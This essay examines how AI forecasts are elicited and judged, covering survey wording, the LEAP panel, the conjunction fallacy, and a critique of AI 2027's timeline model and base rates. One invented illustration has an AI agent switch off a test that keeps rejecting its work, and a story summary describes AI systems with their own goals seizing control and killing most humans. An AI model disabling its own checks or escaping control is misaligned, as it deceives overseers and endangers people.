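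The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 wave defined AGI using both occupations and tasks. AI counts as AGI if a commercial system can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same results describes the threshold differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The median expert's date was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. That is close to the older survey's date of 2047 for all tasks, but the two dates can't show a trend because the surveys differ in respondents, outcome and condition.

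The answer format can affect people's estimates more than the description of the event does. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the institute surveyed the public about the chance that humans will be extinct by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower.

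Readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* offered two explanations. One is that people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, so each format brings a different range of numbers to mind. The other is that the examples influenced the answers, because someone who has just read about lightning deaths starts from a very small number. The survey changed the format and the examples together, so it can't separate their effects. A commenter proposed swapping the examples, giving rare events to people who answer in percentages and everyday ones, such as a coin toss, to people who answer in odds.

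An employee of the institute wrote in the same discussion that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among tournament participants, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still be a factor of 750. The tournament's median forecasts of human extinction by 2100 were 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, and they were collected without such a check. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the numbers could be too high or too low.

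This is a serious weakness for the bottom tier of a ranking. The gap between 4% and 0.004% can reverse a decision about a safeguard, and the median in the public survey moved much further than that. An author who relies on people's estimates of rare outcomes should at least ask in both forms and publish both answers. If the answers differ by a factor of a thousand, people probably don't have a settled belief about the outcome.

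Changing the date can also make a disagreement look larger or smaller. Rodriguez and Harris discuss a later project by the institute that brought together 22 people with opposite views of AI. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The same groups put the risk of a wider set of AI-caused disasters, including the loss of half the human population, at 40% and 30% over the next 1,000 years. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing, though the wider definition also brought the figures closer.

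### One number, three questions

The wording that caused trouble for LEAP was less conspicuous than any of these. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI progress. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues turned these predicted vote shares into chances. A critic then showed that people had confused three questions:

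| Question | Kind of answer | Critic's example |
|---|---|---|
| Will progress be rapid? | Probability of an outcome | 23% |
| Will the panel pick "rapid"? | Probability of a verdict | 36% |
| What share of panelists will pick "rapid"? | Predicted share of votes | 37% or 23%, depending on the scoring |

The second row starts from a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. This person expects the panel to pick "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. The panel can therefore reach that verdict in two ways:

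0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361.

The forecaster should answer 36%, although their belief about AI is still 23%. If the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, the answer would be about 28%. The verdict and the outcome are equally likely if the panel is always right or if its two kinds of error cancel out. In this example, they would cancel if the panel wrongly picked "rapid" only about 3% of the time. When a forecaster thinks an outcome is unlikely, a false "rapid" has many more chances to occur than a missed one, so the verdict usually gets the higher probability.

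A vote share is a different kind of quantity. A pollster may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. In the critic's example the panel has 57 members, of whom 49 would vote "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 would do so otherwise. With a 23% belief in rapid progress, the average number of votes is

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21,

or about 37% of the panel. The median is 13 votes, or 23% of the panel, because there is a 77% chance of exactly that result. (The critic gave 20 and 11 votes, which don't follow from these inputs.)

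The forecaster should report the average if the scoring rule penalises the square of the error, and the median if it penalises the plain size of the error. Murphy and colleagues say they score single-number estimates by squared error, so the best answer here would be 37%. The median matches the forecaster's 23% belief only by coincidence, because someone who gave rapid progress a 1% or 49% chance would have the same median of 13 votes.

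Working backwards from an answer to a panelist's belief is even harder. A panelist who expected 49 or 13 votes and answered "23%" would have to believe that rapid progress had less than a 1% chance. A panelist who expected everyone to recognise the truth in 2030 and vote for it would give the same answer if they believed the chance was 23%. Readers can't tell from the published average which of these beliefs panelists held.

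Probably few panelists did such sums during the survey. One respondent, a superforecaster, later admitted misreading the question. In the eight sample explanations that Murphy and colleagues print, respondents discuss robots, hype and the length of tasks AI can complete, and one gives a 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. None of them mentions how panelists will vote. The explanations read like answers to "Will progress be rapid?", though they are only a few of those collected.

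By early December 2025 the institute had changed the paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will pick the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question the experts were asked, but we still don't know which question each person answered. The 23% is therefore probably a mixture of beliefs about AI and guesses about how panelists will vote.

The original reading had spread by then. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported the odds that experts "gave" the tech leaders' timeline. In a December summary, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) wrote that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

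### A verdict in place of an outcome

The institute asked the question indirectly because it wants to learn over the years which groups forecast accurately, and no database records whether progress was "rapid". A vote in December 2030 gives it an outcome to score the forecasts against. The panel's team also argued that the group's judgment deserves more trust than any one member's. Even if a panelist will call progress rapid whatever happens, it is still useful to know what that person expects everyone else to say.

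The critic accepted the need for a question that can be scored but doubted that one answer could separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. A forecaster who expects half the panel to say "rapid" may think rapid progress has an even chance and the panel will be unanimous either way. Another who gives the same answer may think the panel votes more or less at random. The critic proposed asking separately for the chance of each scenario, the panel's most likely verdict, and the share of votes if a given scenario comes true. The institute could publish the answers about AI now and wait until 2030 to score the answers about votes. The survey would take a few more minutes, but that seems worthwhile for the question most readers cared about.

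The result of a future vote also depends on who is on the panel. The institute told participants that the panel consisted of 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry experts and 35% policy experts, and that it would recruit a panel with this composition if LEAP no longer existed or had changed a lot. Of the experts who answered in the first three surveys, about 22% were computer scientists and 20% were economists. If computer scientists are quicker than economists to call progress rapid, the two panels would judge the same world differently. There were few differences between the professions' forecasts in the early surveys, which makes this less worrying, but the professions may differ in other ways when they judge in 2030 what has already happened.

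Prize money can also distort answers. Murphy and colleagues chose "proper" scoring rules, which give people the best expected score for reporting what they believe, but they add that large prizes for the top performers can undermine this incentive. For example, suppose ten forecasters all think an event has a 70% chance, and there is one prize for the best score. If nine say 70% and the tenth says 100%, the tenth wins alone whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. If the tenth also said 70%, all ten would tie.

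The institute doesn't score answers to some questions. It declared the impact scale too subjective to resolve and instead offered ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful explanations. Respondents then have no incentive to predict other people's votes, but they also face no penalty for giving a careless number.

In its 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute made the AGI question clearer by asking for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Respondents are still forecasting a panel's judgement, and the panel could reach a "yes" in the same two ways as in the critic's example.

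### From many answers to one

For most questions, LEAP reports the median of people's answers, which a few extreme answers can't move much. For the three scenarios it reports the mean, because each person's figures add up to 100% and the means do too, while the medians may not. For example, if three people divide 100% among three scenarios as 70/20/10, 10/70/20 and 20/10/70, the median for every scenario is 20%, and the medians add up to only 60%.

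A few high answers can raise the mean well above the median. If five experts answered 5%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 60%, the mean would be 23% and the median 15%. The actual answers for the rapid scenario were spread out in a similar way, with the middle half between 10% and 30% and a tenth at 50% or more. "The average expert" refers to the mean, so a headline about the typical expert might have used a lower number from the same data.

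For very small chances, the mean and median can differ enormously. If nine people say one in a million and one person says 10%, the median is one in a million but the mean is about 1%. A list that uses means will therefore give that outcome a probability 10,000 times higher than a list that uses medians. Neither figure shows that the group holds two incompatible opinions, which a reader would need to know.

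Murphy and colleagues also report that 23% of experts expect AI to saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. The 23% is the share of experts whose median forecast was a score of at least 90%. If every expert had given saturation a 40% chance, that share would have been zero. A share of 23% is consistent with an average probability anywhere from about 12% to 61%, depending on how confident the experts are in their forecasts.

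Ranges need as much care as averages because they can measure different things. Asked what share of US working hours generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert said 18%. The middle half of the experts' central estimates ran from 9% to 30%, which shows how much they disagree. The median expert's own lower and upper quartiles, a measure of individual uncertainty, were 9% and 28%. To capture both, Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's answers and pooled the curves. The middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

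They then split its variance, a measure of spread, into two parts:

total variance = average variance within experts' forecasts + variance between experts' average forecasts.

For working hours in 2030, uncertainty within individual forecasts made up 53% of the total uncertainty, and disagreement between experts made up the other 47%. Karger and Kuusela (2026) used a similar method to identify what people disagree about when forecasting AI's economic effects. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a pooled forecast may not be well calibrated even if every forecaster is.

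A published date can also depend on which part of a combined answer gets reported. In the 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave an 80% chance to the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75% chance that it happens by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% gives overall chances of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years. The calculation is rough because it multiplies medians that may come from different people. On a list that calls anything with at least a 50% chance "likely", AGI by 2050 would qualify under the conditional figure but not the overall one.

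## Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

The members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel judged long descriptions of 2030 that included details such as dishwashing robots and prize-winning novels. Each added detail makes a future less probable, but often makes readers believe in it more.

Here is one invented event, told at three lengths:

- In 2029, the payment system of a large European bank fails for a day.
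- In 2029, an AI agent that maintains a large European bank's software installs a faulty update, and the payment system fails for a day.
- In 2029, an AI agent that maintains a large European bank's software learns to switch off a test that keeps rejecting its work. One Friday it installs a faulty update. The engineer who would have noticed is on leave, and the payment system fails for a day.

The three versions are nested, like the earlier claims about AI and software engineering. Suppose the bare failure has a 10% chance, and AI agents cause a fifth of such failures, while things like power cuts and tired programmers cause the rest. The version with the faulty update then has a 2% chance. If one in 50 of those cases also involves the disabled test, the Friday and the absent engineer, the full story has a 0.04% chance. Yet the full story reads like something that happened, because it supplies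 a cause and some ordinary bad luck, which the bare version leaves out.

### Linda, and the forecasters in Istanbul

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Their best-known test describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although the second answer can't be right, 85% of them chose it.

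Tversky and Kahneman argue that people make this mistake because they judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not at all like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" seems to fit her better than "bank teller" does. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everybody ranked the statements correctly.

When 119 other students rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, 82% still rated the conjunction higher. Reading "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist" makes less sense in that format, so it probably doesn't fully explain the error. Expertise in the subject didn't help much either. Practising physicians ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone in 91% of direct comparisons. Training in statistics did help when the two statements appeared side by side. Only 36% of graduate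 students who had taken several statistics courses made the error on Linda.

Readers of AI scenarios seldom see the short version beside the long one. The experiments closest to their situation therefore gave each version to different people. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts and many of them users of scenarios. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so the less probable event got more than three times the probability. (These are geometric means, which very high answers affect less.)

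The same forecasters put the probability of a 30% drop in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of that drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. A group of 245 students gave a 2.2% probability to a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% to such a flood after an earthquake in California.

No individual forecaster contradicted themselves, and the story about Poland may have taught the second group something. Somebody who can't think of any route to a diplomatic break will give it a tiny probability, and can reasonably raise that on hearing of one. In that case 0.14% was too low, and the story partly corrected it. That doesn't make the estimates more reliable, because they depended on whether someone had given the forecasters a route. A person judging one story alone can't tell whether it has shown them a possibility they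 had overlooked or just made the event seem likelier than it is.

The error is more common when one part of a story seems to cause another. Asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age described a second, unrelated man instead, the error rate halved to 29%. Tversky and Kahneman think the conditional probability (how likely a heart attack is for a man over 55) comes to mind first and pulls the estimate up. Similarly, someone who reads that China steals an American company's AI model and the race between the two countries intensifies is likely to notice how well the second event follows from the first and forget to ask how likely the theft was.

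Adding a motive can also make an event seem likelier. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. The figure rose to 50% when the finding was that he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The researchers found that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader, which are also the qualities a good scenario writer looks for in a detail.

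The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that errors of this kind disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the dispute and sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach, but much less with his wish to discredit the original findings. The 1983 experiments already contained evidence for both sides, because students made the error much less often when they estimated frequencies, but some still made it. When they estimated percentages in the health survey, 65% made the error. When they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% did, and when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, 11% did.

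The men in a health survey can be counted, but 2030 will happen only once. An author could instead ask readers to picture 100 possible versions of 2030, then say how many include a failure of the bank's system and how many of those failures are caused by an AI agent. That seems worth trying, though Tversky and Kahneman's counting tests don't show whether it would work. They also warn that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the error rates don't show how often people go wrong in daily life.

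### Picturing an outcome and listing its parts

Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) aimed to separate this effect from that of explaining the event. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the others did. In a 1982 study by Gregory and colleagues, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think it could more easily happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

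The effect depends on how easy the event is to picture. Sherman and colleagues reported in 1985 that people who tried to imagine catching a disease with vague, hard-to-picture symptoms judged it less likely than people who hadn't tried. If the same holds for AI, people ranking futures will favour those that contain easily pictured scenes, such as a stolen model or a vote in a closed room. A gradual loss of skill across thousands of offices is much harder to picture, so readers may rate it too low.

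Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account, support theory, in 1994. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description brings some amount of evidence to mind, which they called its support, s. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Describing an event as a list of its parts (known as unpacking) usually brings more support to mind than naming it as a whole. If "an AI disaster by 2035" has a support of 2 for someone and "no AI disaster" has 8, they will give the disaster a probability of 2 / (2 + 8), or 20%. Suppose a questionnaire replaces the first phrase with "an AI-run cyberattack, an engineered disease, a market crash set off by trading agents, or some other AI disaster", and these parts have supports of 1, 1, 0.5 and 1. The disaster's support is now 3.5, so its probability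 rises to 3.5 / (3.5 + 8), or about 30%, even though the event is the same.

Unpacking an event into a list of possibilities joined by "or" doesn't change its true probability, while adding details to a story with "and" lowers it. Both can raise the judged probability. But unpacking can also lower it. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming only unusual examples of a category can make it seem less likely, apparently because people then think about the unusual cases and forget the common ones.

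Experts are susceptible too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists worked through scenarios for the future of countries they knew well. As they elaborated the possibilities, they judged each one more likely, until the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The effect was strongest among the specialists he called foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big one, and who had been the better forecasters. Because they were more open to new ideas, they took each new story seriously, even when they should have doubted it.

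Dividing every answer by the total brings the sum back to 100%, but it doesn't correct for uneven attention. If participants spend an hour on one future and a minute on the others, the first future's share is still too high after the division.

Scenarios can also make people less certain, the opposite of what these experiments suggest. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after constructing several scenarios, which is an improvement for anyone whose ranges were too narrow. The results are compatible because the effect can depend on what people believed beforehand. Several stories will show someone fixed on one future that others are possible, but they may lead someone who already takes many futures seriously to believe too much in all of them. Wider ranges are not necessarily better calibrated, so Schoemaker's result supports using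 several scenarios to make people less fixed in their opinions, but it is little evidence about whether to take probabilities from them.

### A best guess with long odds

The best-known AI story of recent years is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story begins in mid-2025 with AI systems that are getting better at programming. By early 2027 they are close to automating it, and China steals the leading American company's model. The systems then speed up the research that improves them, and within about a year they far surpass the best humans at every mental task. Evidence emerges that they have goals of their own. A committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the race continues, and by 2030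 AI systems control nearly everything and kill almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the other, the company pauses for a few months and switches to a safer design, and humanity survives.

*AI 2027* calls its scenario a "best guess". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. On the most important questions, such as timing, government involvement and whether the systems would share human goals, they tried to write what they thought most likely. They then filled in many details they considered improbable. For instance, the systems in the story come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any goal, and Lifland recalls giving that outcome a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

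Even the best guess can be unlikely to be right. Someone predicting the exact score of a football match may sensibly pick 1–1 and still expect to be wrong most of the time.

Lifland also pointed out that a story built from the likeliest development each month will probably be calmer than the real future. Suppose some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The writer will leave it out every time, but the chance that it happens at least once in 30 months is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. To correct for this, the writer has to include some shocks, each improbable on its date, and critics can call any of them far-fetched. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few.

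The team wrote a second ending partly because a single one might have made them look more certain than they were. This applies Schoemaker's remedy to only part of the story, because the two endings share everything up to the vote, including the theft and the near-automation of programming by early 2027. Comparing them will lead a reader to consider different answers about who survives, but not about when any of this happens.

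### The year in the title

The title gives the year the authors considered most likely (the mode), or close to it, rather than the date by which they thought the chance reached 50% (the median). The two can be years apart. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 13% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, and spread the other 50% over later years and "never". The mode is then 2027 and the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster gives an 84% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in 2027.

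When the project began, 2027 was also Kokotajlo's median. His median had moved later by the time of publication, but Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. One author has since defended using the mode, provided that it isn't too far out in the forecaster's range and that readers know about it. That is reasonable for a story, but many more people will see the year in the title than will read an explanation of what it means.

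AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records its authors' median dates for AGI, which have moved a good deal. AGI here means AI that matches top experts at practically every mental task.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
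| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When the story appeared, neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland thought AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2027. Their forecasts had also changed over the years. In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would bring humanity past a point of no return by 2030. He later moved the date up to 2027, kept it there for about two years, and then moved it back almost to 2030. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021. Given these changes, it seems unwise to rely heavily on a single year.

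Several newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat. The AI Futures Project objects that they compared its old most likely year (the mode) with a newer median, or with the output of a new model run with Lifland's settings instead of Kokotajlo's. The comparison does exaggerate the change, since Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, while counting from the year in the title gives nearly three and a half. The project also complains that some articles implied it had been confident about 2027, which it never was.

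### The model behind the date

*AI 2027* came with appendices that forecast when AI would reach "superhuman coder", a system that does any coding task as well as the leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. A physicist who writes as titotal examined the forecast's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and thinks the project may have spread so widely because it combined a gripping story with seemingly rigorous research.

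One of the two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability, and this time horizon had been doubling at regular intervals. The authors gave a weight of about 40% to a curve on which the doublings themselves speed up. The first takes 4.5 months, and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for all the doublings is then

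4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

In the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into less than four years, and the horizon reaches infinity on the same date whatever its starting value. A Reddit user tested this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. titotal accepts that such a curve could be an approximation over a short period, but found hardly any evidence for this one. titotal also pointed out that the model's original version treated the 10% as exactly known.

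Past data can't show which curve is right. titotal drew six that can all be said to fit the measurements if one accepts some argument for discounting the data points that don't match. The forecast dates depend on how long a task a superhuman coder must be able to complete. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the forecast with Lifland, had set that length at 1.5 months, and Lifland had set it at ten years.

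| Assumption about growth | Date at 1.5 months | Date at ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% quicker than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| Each doubling 10% quicker, plus help from AI | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the recent, faster rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Slow acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at the long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
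| Growth that soon levels off | never | never |

titotal endorses none of these. The team behind *AI 2027* liked the exercise and wrote that it would have suited their own blog.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project thanked titotal, paid $500 for the errors found, and reported how the corrections changed the forecast. They disagreed with most of titotal's other criticisms. Fixing one bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the fixes together, including some from another critic and a few of their own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 in the version with Lifland's settings. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

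They stood by the accelerating curve and now think they gave it too little weight. They argue that an AI that outperforms humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some point become faster than steady doubling. This is a decent argument that some acceleration will come eventually, but it doesn't show that each doubling will take 10% less time or that the acceleration has already started, and the date depends on both.

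titotal and Lifland disagree more deeply about whether to use such models at all. titotal wants a model to have strong theoretical or empirical support before anyone bases life plans on it, and recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answers that people can't avoid making assumptions, since a student who ignores AI when choosing law school has in effect assumed that AGI is far away. Lifland also argues that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. Another response, *The practical value of flawed models*, praises titotal's technical work but doubts the wider conclusions.

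Lifland is right that people who refuse to give a number still act on one. That argument supports using the model as a rough aid to thought, but many readers took the model for the foundation of the story. Lifland told AXRP that the forecasts of AI's arrival and later speed-up came fairly late in the work, and that they influenced the spacing of some milestones but mainly served to explain the authors' reasoning. The story's date came first, so the appendices can't count as independent evidence for it. Correcting the model by more than two years changed none of the story's dates.

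### Marking their own work

The detail in *AI 2027* makes the story improbable as a whole, but it also lets people check the story piece by piece. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the story's predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the measurable quantities was very roughly 65% of the story's pace, and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. Its latest update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), puts actual progress at 70–90% of the story's pace and moves the authors' expected dates slightly earlier.

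Those figures imply a delay of only about two to nine months. The story gets from mid-2025 to nearly automated programming in about 20 months. At 90% of that pace it would take 22 months, and at 70% it would take 29, so the milestone would arrive between roughly May and December 2027. This assumes the pace holds, but the later part of the story depends on AI speeding up its own development, which the early months could hardly test. The update still treats full automation of coding as a future event, so at least the fastest of titotal's curves rose too quickly.

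The people who wrote the forecast also graded it. They chose which statements counted as predictions, how to turn each one into a rate of progress, and how much weight to give it. To their credit, they have published unflattering results. But someone with no stake in the forecast could choose differently, because a statement such as "AI systems are speeding up research" is open to interpretation.

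The confidence behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, rests partly on an earlier success. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. He had meant to continue it as far as AGI but stopped at 2026 because he "chickened out", as he put it in the forum post announcing *AI 2027*. His team credits the 2021 story with anticipating systems that reason step by step, American export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million.

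Kokotajlo's forecast also got some things wrong. He expected AI to reach expert level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at about that level in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories, which has not happened on nearly the scale he described. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* concludes that a reader who missed the date could take the piece for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, co-authored *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, but his verdict seems about right.

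The 2021 story is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where AI was heading. It is weaker evidence about stories in general, because people remember it for its successful predictions, and nobody keeps a collection of the 2021 AI stories that turned out wrong. It also ends before the stage that matters most in *AI 2027*, when AI systems take over AI research, so its success is little evidence of whether he can forecast what happens after that.

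### What a story can establish

Writing a story through to the end tests whether its parts fit together. The authors of *AI 2027* tried for some time to write a happy ending in which humanity had far longer than two or three months to make its AI safe. According to Lifland, they couldn't find international politics to go with it that seemed realistic to them. An abstract argument could easily have passed over that obstacle. They learned that their hopeful ending depends on the safety problem being solvable in a hurry, and readers who think that governments could agree to a longer pause now know exactly which assumption to attack. (A few writers' failure to imagine such an agreement doesn't show that it can't happen.)

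An outcome is also at least as probable as any one story that leads to it, so a reader who gives the racing ending of *AI 2027* a 1% chance has to give human extinction at least 1%. But the reader can't get that 1% from the story itself, however well its events follow from one another, because a coherent story can be written about a great many futures and only one of them will happen.

The minimum may also be far below the true probability. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people who judge by scenarios overestimate the probability of outcomes that need a series of likely steps and underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. The biological weapon in *AI 2027* is one such way. Lifland says the authors thought human defeat was close to inevitable once hostile AI systems were running everything, and the weapon was just the method they chose to write about.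 Showing that this weapon would fail rules out only one route to extinction, while the probability of extinction is the total over all routes, including those nobody has described.

Parts of an improbable story can be probable. If a story makes ten independent claims with an 80% chance each, all ten come true only about 11% of the time, but on average eight do. Someone ranking AI futures could therefore put *AI 2027* as a whole near the bottom and still put "a foreign government steals a leading American AI model by 2030" near the top. They would have to judge that claim separately from the story, starting with how often governments have stolen such things before.

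## Base rates, and which ones apply to AI

The base rate for the theft in *AI 2027* would be how often governments have stolen a rival's most valuable technology. A forecaster would start from that figure, then adjust it for whatever is special about the new case. This is a useful check on scenarios because the base rate doesn't depend on how gripping the story is. The hard part is deciding which past cases are comparable.

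Suppose a historian found that foreign governments had obtained the main secrets of 6 out of 10 major weapons programmes within five years, the source code of 3 out of 60 large software companies, and the models of 1 out of 8 AI companies. The theft of a leading AI model belongs to all three groups, known as reference classes, so its base rate in this made-up example is 60%, 5% or 12.5%, depending on which class is used. Rechecking the counts would not settle which rate to use, because all three counts could be correct.

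Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and usually treat it as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that most other accounts of probability share it. Defining probability as a person's degree of belief, and accepting any consistent set of beliefs, avoids the problem, but Hájek objects that it leaves unclear why anyone should let such numbers guide their actions. He prefers to treat every probability as conditional. On this view, the theft has a 60% chance given that it resembles thefts from weapons programmes, and a 5% chance given that it resembles thefts from software companies. He concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which figure to act on.

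Insurers can group drivers by city, then by age and type of car, and each narrower group resembles the customer more but contains fewer past accidents. They can tolerate this problem because they make many predictions, so they can be wrong about one driver and still set sensible premiums. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for anyone who predicts many cases at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. The first arrival of AGI is an individual case, so forecasters can't make up for an error about it across many similar predictions, as insurers can.

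### Seventy years without success

If something has never happened, its frequency so far is zero, which is a poor estimate of its future. The mathematician Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. Assume that each year has the same unknown chance of success, treat every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, and revise with each year's result. After T years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(T + 2), as if you had seen one success and one failure before you began counting. The chance of failing for another n years is

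(T + 1)/(T + 2) × (T + 2)/(T + 3) × … × (T + n)/(T + n + 1) = (T + 1)/(T + n + 1),

so the chance of at least one success in that time is n/(T + n + 1).

Researchers usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If nobody has built AGI yet, that makes 70 years of failure by 2026, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. If we instead start counting in 2012, when a neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest set off the current boom, T is 14 and the chance is 10/25, or 40%.

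| Counting from | Reason for starting there | Chance of AGI in 2026–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers begin trying to express reasoning in symbols | 2.6% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 11% |
| 1956 | AI becomes a research field | 12% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable | 27% |
| 2012 | Neural networks take off | 40% |

All the starting dates except 2012 come from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The probabilities rise down the table because a later start leaves out more failures. Anyone who believes that a breakthrough justifies a later start therefore gets a higher probability from less evidence. Starting in 2025, on the grounds that AI agents were such a breakthrough, would give 10/12, or 83%.

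The rule also uses nothing about AI except that AGI hasn't arrived. Davidson calculated a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, based on 64 years of failure and 16 years remaining. Six years later, the same calculation gives 12%, even though AI has improved enormously, because more years of failure and a shorter wait can only lower the result.

### A lower starting guess

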